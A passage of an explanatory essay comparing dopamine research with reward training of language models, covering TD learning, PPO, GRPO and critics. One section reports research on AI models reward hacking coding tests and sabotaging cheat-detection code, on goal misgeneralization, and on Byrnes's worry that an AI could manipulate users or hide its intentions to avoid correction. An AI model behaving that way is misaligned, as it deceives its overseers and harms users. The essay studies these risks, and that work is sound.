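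This makes sense if the bird had learned to expect a mistake half the time. If a good syllable counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, his expectation is 0.5, so a good syllable gives an error of +0.5. The researchers also distorted a second syllable only 20% of the time. For that syllable the expectation is 0.8, so singing it well gives an error of only +0.2. As predicted, the neurons responded less to it.

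In 2018 two groups showed that these signals can change the song. They used light to activate the dopamine fibres whenever a bird sang a syllable at a chosen pitch, and over several days the birds shifted towards that pitch. Young birds that lost these dopamine neurons copied their tutor's song less accurately.

Social context also changes which events dopamine responds to. In a later experiment with thirsty males, dopamine responded to both water cues and singing errors when a bird was alone. When he was courting a female, both responses shrank, and her calls during his song triggered a large dopamine release in Area X.

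The finch also learns the standard of good singing. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, point out that reinforcement learning takes a reward function for granted, so it doesn't explain where the finch's reward function comes from. They simulated a brain circuit that learns, from exposure to the tutor's song, to cancel that song out. After training, the circuit is quiet when the bird's own sound matches the tutor's and active when it doesn't. A simple artificial agent trained with this error signal learned to copy real songs.

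The simulation shows that a brain could build such a signal without an outside judge, and one version matched recordings from adult finches fairly well. It doesn't establish that young finches build theirs this way. However they do it, two finches with the same genes but different tutors would practise towards different songs.

### A salt cue that turned attractive

Robots A and B had different reward functions from the start, but in the salt experiment Byrnes uses to illustrate his model, what the rats wanted changed overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with three levers: one signalled very salty water, one sugar water and one nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

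The researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. The next day, before tasting the salty water again, the rats approached the salt lever, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

A rat deprived of salt and a rat with enough salt respond to the same lever in opposite ways, despite having the same learning rule and identical training. For a theory of values, this difference is more useful than what the result implies about TD models. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the result contradicts those models, but it rules out only learners that rely on stored values alone.

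A single reward function can describe this if it takes the state of the body into account. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an ordinary reinforcement learner such a function. In a simplified version, the body's target salt level is 10, and the reward is how much closer a mouthful brings the body to that target. If the level is 10, a mouthful that adds 3 makes it 3 too high, so the reward is −3. If the level is 5, the same mouthful shrinks the gap from 5 to 2, so the reward is +3.

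Dopamine responses depend on bodily need. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution, and found that less dopamine then accompanied the one they no longer wanted. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, gave salt-deprived rats salt solution until they had had enough. The rats' dopamine response to it dropped sharply just before they lost interest, and only after they had received about as much salt as such rats typically lose.

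But dopamine may not be what makes a rat seek salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen and colleagues (2019) blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and rats that lacked salt still sought it as much as before. The drug did have an effect, because it changed how much water they drank. A signal can therefore track what an animal wants without being necessary for the animal to want it.

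### Two robots with the same reward

Even identical reward functions would not guarantee identical values. Suppose robots C and D both get a reward of 1 for reaching apples. Apples always grow beside a red gate in C's garden, while apples and red gates appear independently in D's. Each robot estimates the value of a place by adding up the values of what it sees there, then uses the same error to correct all of those values. The gate is easier to see, so its learning rate is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for apples.

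| Robot | Value of a red gate | Value of apples | Value of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, apples always by the gate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D, apples and gates independent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C gives the gate three times as much credit as the apples because it learns about the gate three times as fast. Nothing in C's garden corrects this, because the two amounts of credit add up to the right total. If someone moves both robots to a garden with a red gate at one end and apples at the other, D goes to the apples and C goes to the gate.

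C will recover if it keeps learning. Each unrewarded visit reduces the gate's value by 30%, so after four visits it falls from 0.75 to about 0.18, below the 0.25 that C assigns to apples. But an agent that has stopped learning would keep going to the gate, and some mistakes cause harm the first time, before an agent can learn from them.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in 2% of levels were much less likely to miss it.

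The agents were small and the game was simple, but the experiment isolates the cause well. The reward function and learning rule stayed the same, and a slight change in the training levels altered what the agents pursued.

### Changing the instruction but not the reward

Language models begin reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from human text, so the same reward can teach them different lessons depending on how they interpret the task. In 2025 researchers tested this with inoculation prompting, in which trainers openly ask the model during training for a behaviour they don't want it to learn.

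Daniel Tan and colleagues gave a simple example in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning to train a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still in capitals, if that instruction was absent. Apparently, because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

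MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used actual rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit before a test could fail, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats earned full reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

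In another run, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75 to 90% lower. Both runs used the same reward function and rewarded nearly the same behaviour. The likely explanation is that rewarding cheating strengthened a general willingness to break rules only when the cheating was forbidden. These tests measure behaviour, so they are indirect evidence of what a model cares about, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward and the learning rule together determine a system's values.

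The content of the training matters in more benign cases too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that older Claude models almost stopped misbehaving in one set of fictional dilemmas after they were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Training directly on situations like the test also raised test scores, but it didn't improve results in separate audits. Someone who looked only at how strongly each method rewarded good behaviour would probably have expected the direct training to work better.

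Nobody can yet predict such effects reliably. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

### Does training by reward make an agent want reward?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the idea that capable agents always come to pursue reward itself. If they did, differences in experience would matter much less, and knowing the reward function could be enough to predict which values form.

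Turner suggests thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater". Suppose a person rewards Turner's litter-picking robot by pressing a button, and the robot later learns that the button exists. It could press the button itself, but it makes decisions using routines for dealing with rubbish. Those routines would not favour pressing the button, because doing so would only turn the robot into one that presses buttons and would not clear any rubbish.

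Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that care only about that. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, for instance, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. CoinRun fits this reasoning, since running right worked just as well in training as seeking the coin.

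Some reinforcement learning methods have been proven to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as thorough exploration. If the proofs applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to take it.

Turner later restricted the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which do no planning and raise the probability of actions that led to better-than-usual reward. This excludes the planning agents Byrnes writes about, though Turner expects similar conclusions for many of them. Turner also concedes in the essay that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. The independent writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His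 objection prompted a LessWrong user to ask for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

In a follow-up, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022 he had assumed that an agent would lack the concept of reward early in training, so reward could not strengthen a desire for it. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

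Language models often cheat on tests, but this doesn't necessarily show that they want reward. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led models towards rewriting their own reward function, the models rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's view, but it covers only one way of seeking reward. Turner acknowledges that a model writing "to get higher reward" in its reasoning might want reward or might just mean "to do well".

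He has also said what would prove him wrong. In more than 70% of varied cases, a system would have to choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could do only one. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and do both without being trained or told to.

### The Era of Experience and Byrnes's reply

In 2025 Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of TD learning, became involved in a dispute about AI values. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience to surpass people. They recommend rewards that measure the results of an action rather than a person's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, not from what an expert thought of the recipe.

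Silver and Sutton propose that a second network could work out the reward from the user's goal. If the user typed "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination. They think people could often correct a bad reward function this way before it did serious harm, but say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

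Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn like this but expects the plan to fail. A fitness assistant could raise the recorded step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the assistant could increase its reward by threatening or manipulating the user. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous when a powerful agent pursues it.

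Engineers deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward function and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works now, but he expects it to stop working once an AI system can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its intentions.

His other worry is that a planning agent judges its plans with its learned estimates of value, which may differ from the reward function in new situations. For instance, many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though it would trigger reward in their brains, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to help themselves abstain. These choices are admirable in a person, but a programmer who had written that person's reward function would have lost control of the person's behavior.

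Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent could notice when it was causing distress and change its behaviour. Byrnes replies that an agent could notice distress without caring about it. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this doesn't make them want Ahmed to have any. Most people do have some concern for others, which Byrnes attributes to the human reward function, though he admits he doesn't know how that part of it works.

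Byrnes gives good reasons to doubt this plan, but his claim that every mixture of signals would be dangerous is less well supported. He gives examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, which is useful but doesn't prove the claim. Silver and Sutton don't explain why a very capable agent would let people keep correcting it.

Both sides of this dispute accept TD learning. Sutton helped invent it, and Byrnes uses it in his model of the brain. They disagree about what would happen if a powerful learner had a certain reward function, and forty years of success in predicting reward do not settle that question.

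### What the newer theories add to the learning rule

Advocates of the brain-based theories can fairly reply that they never said a learning rule determines values. Byrnes's theory is largely about the reward function, and shard theory is about how values grow out of particular rewards and experiences. They can treat the robots in the garden as a reason to study the brain's reward function, because without it half of the explanation is missing.

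I think this reply succeeds against the objection that the theories draw the wrong conclusion from TD learning.

The match between dopamine and TD errors supports only the learning rule, so claims about the reward function need separate evidence.

The Asterisk essay cites some of that evidence. Work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. The essay also notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. Byrnes's proposal that the brain has many training signals is therefore realistic. But neither finding shows that inborn circuits detect another person's feelings in the way his account of compassion requires.

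A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which the essay describes, also gives some support to the idea that a crude inborn signal can lead to a sophisticated concept. A simulated infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move, which picks out hands because hands move objects. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then learn to tell where somebody is looking. But the model is about learning to recognise things, and an infant that can follow a person's gaze need not care about the person.

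The best support for shard theory comes from AI experiments. The results from CoinRun and Anthropic fit its claim that an agent's values depend on what it was doing and thinking when it received reward. The results also fit other theories of generalisation, and they don't depend on what dopamine neurons do.

### Using dopamine to find out what is rewarding

Dopamine research still supports the theories' assumption that brains learn from reward by correcting errors. The finch and salt experiments also show that the brain can generate the reward internally, and that this reward can depend on learned standards, bodily needs and the presence of others. These findings make a rich human reward function more plausible, but they don't establish what it contains.

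Dopamine recordings could also help identify what the brain treats as rewarding. If a neuron's firing follows the TD error, an experimenter can present an unexpected event and see whether the neuron fires a burst. Gadagkar and his colleagues used a similar method to show that singing a syllable well is rewarding to a finch. In principle, researchers could test the social rewards in Byrnes's theory the same way.

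As in Schultz's monkeys, a dopamine burst can occur either because an event is rewarding in itself or because the animal has learned that it leads to reward. A female's calls might trigger a burst in an adult finch for either reason. Sandeep Robert Datta, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that dopamine seems to signal errors in general, which would add a third possible explanation.

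Researchers could rule out the second explanation by testing animals that have had no chance to learn what an event leads to. For example, a male finch raised without females could hear female calls for the first time while he sang. If his dopamine neurons fired a burst and he then repeated what he had just sung, the calls would probably be part of his inborn reward function. Even then, the experiment would not show whether he had come to care about the female, the calls or the singing.

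## Training language models without a critic

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all assume TD learning, but it played little part in training many recent language models. After January 2025, most developers of open models adopted a simpler method with no critic. If AI systems don't learn from TD errors, evidence that dopamine neurons signal these errors has less bearing on what the systems learn.

### What a model learns before any reward

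A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent example, in which DeepSeek-AI trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two new models, on 33 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The model is learning from prediction errors, but these errors are about words and involve no reward.

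The result, called a base model, can already do many tasks. Given a few worked examples to imitate, V4-Pro's base model solved 92.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 64.5% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems.

DeepSeek then made specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one first to imitate good examples and then by reinforcement learning. Finally, a single model generated its own answers and was trained to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assigned to each token. In this last stage, reward influenced the model only through the specialists.

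Pre-training also provides far more feedback per token than reinforcement learning. A text of 1,000 tokens gives the model about 1,000 corrections, whereas the reward for a 1,000-token answer is a single number. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly works with concepts and habits the model has already learned from text.

Even so, later training can change a model greatly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, which is all training after pre-training. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The card doesn't separate the effect of reward from that of imitation.

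### PPO and its critic

In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy and each token is an action.

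OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm its researchers had published in 2017. PPO is an actor-critic method, like the pole-balancing program of 1983. The critic is often a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text. This number estimates the reward that the finished answer will get, based on the request and the answer so far. PPO uses these estimates to calculate the TD error, r + γV(next) − V(now), for every token. In the simplest case, γ is 1 and r is zero until the answer ends.

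PPO turns these errors into an advantage for each token, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability. The advantage is the token's own TD error plus all the later ones, each multiplied by λ once for every step it comes after the token. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.) When λ is 0, the advantage is just the token's own error, and when λ is 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus V(now).

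Suppose a model sets up an algebra problem correctly, then makes a mistake, states a wrong result and gets no reward. The table treats each step as a single token.

| Step | V(now) | V(next) | TD error (advantage if λ = 0) | Advantage if λ = 0.5 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation correctly | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
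| States the wrong result | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The mistake gets the most blame at every value of λ. The correct first step gets credit when λ is 0 and some blame when λ is 1.

PPO also limits how far a single update can move each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training has no incentive to raise a probability of 10% above 12%. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that this limit allows likely tokens to gain much more probability than rare ones. A token with a probability of 80% can gain 16 percentage points, while one at 0.1% can gain only 0.02.

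### Why developers dropped the critic

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training. A critic can also be inaccurate and assign credit to the wrong tokens.

In February 2024 Arash Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that language models can be trained without a critic. A critic mainly reduces the noise in each update. This matters a great deal for a network that starts with random behaviour, but less for a pre-trained model, which already writes sensible answers. Ahmadian and colleagues returned to REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, a year after he wrote a paper with Sutton and Barto, so critic-free learning also has roots in the early reinforcement learning community.

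REINFORCE leave-one-out samples several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other three average 1/3 for each correct answer, so its advantage is +2/3. For each wrong answer, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3.

DeepSeek published a similar method the same month in *DeepSeekMath*. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

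advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the same four answers, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If the algebra answer above were one of the two wrong ones, its correct first step would get the same −1 as its mistake.

Including an answer's own score in the average makes little difference. In a group of four, it always shrinks the gap between that score and the average to three-quarters of what it would otherwise be. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If only one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A variant called Dr. GRPO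 leaves out the division because dividing changes how much each question counts.

GRPO can still learn which steps are useful, because its errors in assigning credit partly average out. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and a step appears in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The step gets +1 three times and −1 once, so it becomes more likely.

DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO famous. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and described it in *Nature* that September. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces the project. DeepSeek's earlier work on reasoning had depended on examples that were slow to collect, so the team applied GRPO to a base model without first training it to imitate good answers. The team used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. It also reported abandoning two early attempts, including a search that relied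 on learned values for partial answers.

According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely gave up critics after R1.

### GRPO beside the TD error

| Part of TD learning | What it does there | What GRPO has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, r | Can arrive at any step | One score for the finished answer |
| Value of the present, V(now) | A learned estimate for each situation | The group's average score, which is the same for every token |
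| Value of the next moment, V(next) | Lets the learner correct a prediction before the outcome | Nothing |
| Discount, γ | Makes later rewards count for less | Usually nothing |
| What the error changes | The prediction, and in actor-critic methods also the policy | Only the policy |

GRPO still compares the reward received with the reward expected, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. But it calculates a new expectation for each group and then discards it, instead of improving a stored one over many trials.

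GRPO could not produce the burst at the light or the dip when the juice didn't come in Schultz's recordings, because it doesn't estimate a value for each moment or predict when a reward is due. The strong evidence that dopamine neurons follow TD errors therefore concerns a learning rule that GRPO mostly leaves out.

An animal also couldn't use GRPO in its usual form. A language model can answer the same question 16 times from the same starting point, but a monkey can't return to the same moment and reach for a different lever, so it needs some stored expectation to compare its one result with.

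Some researchers think GRPO departs less from critic-based methods than its formula suggests. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a mathematical argument that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. It also cites evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic. If that is right, GRPO's success may depend on something particular to language models, such as how much they have already learned.

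### Critics return for long tasks

Critics came back when models began to do long tasks as agents. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter report on GLM-5.2, Z.ai had used GRPO for its earlier models, but the tasks for GLM-5.2 were so long that the company split each attempt into pieces. This made attempts hard to average, so Z.ai switched to PPO with a critic.

Hou and colleagues, who developed the method that Z.ai used, describe another problem with GRPO, which can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest has finished. By then the model may have changed. In their method, the model makes one attempt per question and is trained on it immediately, with a critic supplying the expected reward. A smaller model trained this way scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 93.5% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified,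 a set of software problems, the scores were 29.8% and 27.0%.

Partway through training, they also changed which writing style earned reward. The model with a critic adapted faster than one that compared each reward with the average of the last 128. An animal faces much the same problem when the better of two water spouts changes without warning.

The critics in these methods differ from those of 2022. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the final reward of a 1,000-token answer has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the advantage of the first token, so the critic's guesses decide nearly everything. VAPO, a method from 2025, adjusts λ to the length of the answer, L:

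λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

When α is 0.5, λ is 0.998 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000. In both cases, the final reward has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage.

VC-PPO, also from 2025, trains the critic before the policy starts to learn and uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. Qi and colleagues show why using different values helps. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so failure would point to a fault in the method. When the critic learned partly from its own later predictions, it soon appeared almost perfectly accurate, but training remained unstable. The critic had learned to predict targets that contained its own estimates rather than whether answers were correct. Samuel's checkers program had a more extreme version of this problem.

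Training the critic only on final results solved the problem. With this and other changes, such as keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards, training with a critic and one answer per question matched or beat a group method that used 16 answers per question.

*T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work at the command line, goes further and sets both γ and λ to 1 for the policy as well. The policy's advantage at each moment is then just the final reward minus the critic's value for that moment. Even this simple use of a critic needs care. In early runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, one critic's predictions were far worse than always guessing the average reward, until the developers made it learn faster.

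Learned values for each moment have returned, but learning from the next prediction has only partly returned. Several recent methods use later predictions to assign credit to tokens but train the critic on final outcomes. When a reward arrives still mostly doesn't matter, because γ is usually 1.

### When a critic is worth having

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tested how well a group average can replace a critic. The average reward of eight attempts was a poor estimate of the value of each moment within them. Methods with a critic also learned more from the same number of attempts.

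Wei and colleagues give a more general answer, based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A critic reduces noise but adds its own errors. Using more attempts in each update averages out the noise but not the critic's errors, so GRPO should do relatively better with large batches.

| Task | Smallest batch | Result with larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum for 5 steps | GRPO ahead | GRPO stayed ahead |
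| Mathematics, with PPO relying heavily on its critic | PPO ahead | GRPO ahead from 1,024 attempts |
| Mathematics, with PPO relying lightly on its critic | PPO ahead | No clear difference from 256 attempts |
| Command-line tasks | PPO ahead | No clear difference at 2,048 attempts, the largest batch tested |
| Controlling a simulated running robot for 200 steps, with PPO relying lightly on its critic | PPO ahead | PPO still ahead at 65,536 attempts |

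The command-line result comes from only one training run per method and batch size. But the overall pattern fits the theory, in which noise can grow with task length.

This suggests why a brain might keep a critic even if a language model can do without one. Animals learn from few attempts, often over long stretches of behaviour, and these conditions favour critics. The comparison is loose, because the critics in these experiments also had help that no animal gets, such as access to the correct answer and a solution in the mathematics runs.

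### What the laboratories disclose

Two leading developers of open-weight models differed in 2026 on whether to use a critic, so neither approach is a settled standard. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with GRPO, which has no critic. Z.ai used a critic for GLM-5.2 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, kept the same method for GLM-5.3.

Both companies published their algorithms, but the same report lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3 as undisclosed. A model's training data may matter more for predicting its values than whether it was trained with a critic.

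Companies that keep their weights private usually disclose less about their methods. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in the pre-training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. This confirms that both stages affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether training used a critic. In a summary required by European law, OpenAI reported the size of the model's text data as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands.

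Claims about how language models learn from reward therefore rest mainly on open models and academic experiments. The most capable private models may be trained with GRPO, a critic or an unpublished method.

### Value-like signals inside language models

A model trained without a critic can still estimate its own chances of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates with probes, small networks trained to read information from a larger network's internal activity.

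The researchers' first probe used a model's activity before the model began to answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. It worked about as well when they limited it to less than 1% of the units in a given layer. They called these units "value neurons".

To see whether the units mattered, they switched off the top 1% in one layer at a time. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across four layers. Switching off the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. In a further experiment on one layer, scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 percentage points, so the damage varied by task.

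Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict TD errors from the model's activity. They had the model restart its answer several times from the end of each paragraph to estimate its chance of success at that point, and used the change from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. Again, a small share of the units was enough to make the prediction, and the researchers called these units "dopamine neurons". One fired strongly when the model found a key step, and its activity dipped when the model made a mistake.

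When the second probe chose the best of four possible next steps throughout a solution, three models solved an average of 72.3% of problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

These results show that the models' activity contains information about their chances of success, but not that the models learn by TD errors. TD learning trained the first probe, not the language model, and the researchers calculated the TD errors for the second. Dopamine appears to change connections between neurons, but nobody has shown that these units change a model's weights.

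The first probe's predictions were also only modestly accurate. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Using question length alone gave 62%, and for one of the four models it was more accurate than the probe.

Xu and colleagues describe the experiments in which they switched units off as preliminary. Some of the selected units may have unusually large activity, so switching them off could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. Even if the units represent the chance of success, that would not show that the model has a desire to succeed.

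In 2025 Demircan and colleagues reported more direct evidence in Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. The model learned simple reinforcement learning tasks, including a version of the two-step task, from a record of choices and rewards in its input. Its internal activity contained signals that closely matched TD errors, and altering those signals changed its estimates of value. The model had been trained to predict text, so it developed something like TD errors without being trained with them. This resembles meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network's activity can follow a different learning rule from the one that set its weights.

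The two studies suggest that the break with TD learning is less complete than the training formula implies. But they examine what a trained model computes while it works, whereas the dopamine precedent is about a signal that trains the learner. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether reward creates or strengthens the signals found in these studies. If those signals help with training, they might also replace a separate critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes such a method, which estimates value from the internal activity of the model being trained.

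### Dopamine as a learning rate

Some neuroscientists think dopamine may work more like policy gradient methods than the standard theory implies. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman recorded dopamine and movements of the face and body in mice that were learning for the first time that a tone predicted water. Differences in the mice's early dopamine responses to the water predicted differences in their later behaviour, but not how strongly the tone came to signal value.

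They proposed that the mice were directly adjusting their behaviour, as a policy learner does, and that dopamine set the speed of the adjustment. Dopamine would then be the learning rate that multiplies an error from elsewhere, rather than the error itself, as it is in the standard theory.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of −0.5, the change is −0.05. If extra dopamine adds 0.5 to the error, the change becomes zero and the animal keeps its old behaviour. If it doubles the learning rate instead, the change becomes −0.1 and the animal abandons the behaviour faster.

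Coddington and colleagues matched their artificial stimulation to natural dopamine responses and found several effects that fitted dopamine acting as a learning rate better than as an error signal. Coddington also told The Transmitter that animals still release a good deal of dopamine when they receive a reward they have learned to expect, whereas the standard theory predicts almost none. In the learning-rate theory, the response shrinks as behaviour improves but need not disappear. Dudman compares this shrinking to steering a boat, which overshoots if the corrections are large when it is already near the right course.

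Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard size, so updates stay large even when the model has little left to learn. Qi's team removed this step, so the updates shrank as the model improved.

Steinberg's experiment is a problem for the simplest version of the learning-rate theory. When plain water replaced sugar water, rats that received dopamine bursts kept responding to the cue, as expected if the bursts cancelled a negative error. If the bursts had instead sped up learning, the rats should have stopped responding sooner. But the stimulation lasted a second, longer than a typical natural burst, so the result may not show what dopamine normally does.

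Both theories could be right, but about different parts of the brain. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that policy learning explains some learning better, but that TD learning may still take place in the ventral tegmental area and the striatum.

Even if Coddington and colleagues are right, the mouse would not be using GRPO. It would have no group of identical attempts to compare, and engineers normally set a language model's learning rate in advance instead of letting reward adjust it. Coddington and colleagues' theory would also weaken the argument from precedent. That precedent is famous because dopamine seemed to match the TD error, and the closer dopamine is to policy learning, the weaker the claim that it carries that error.
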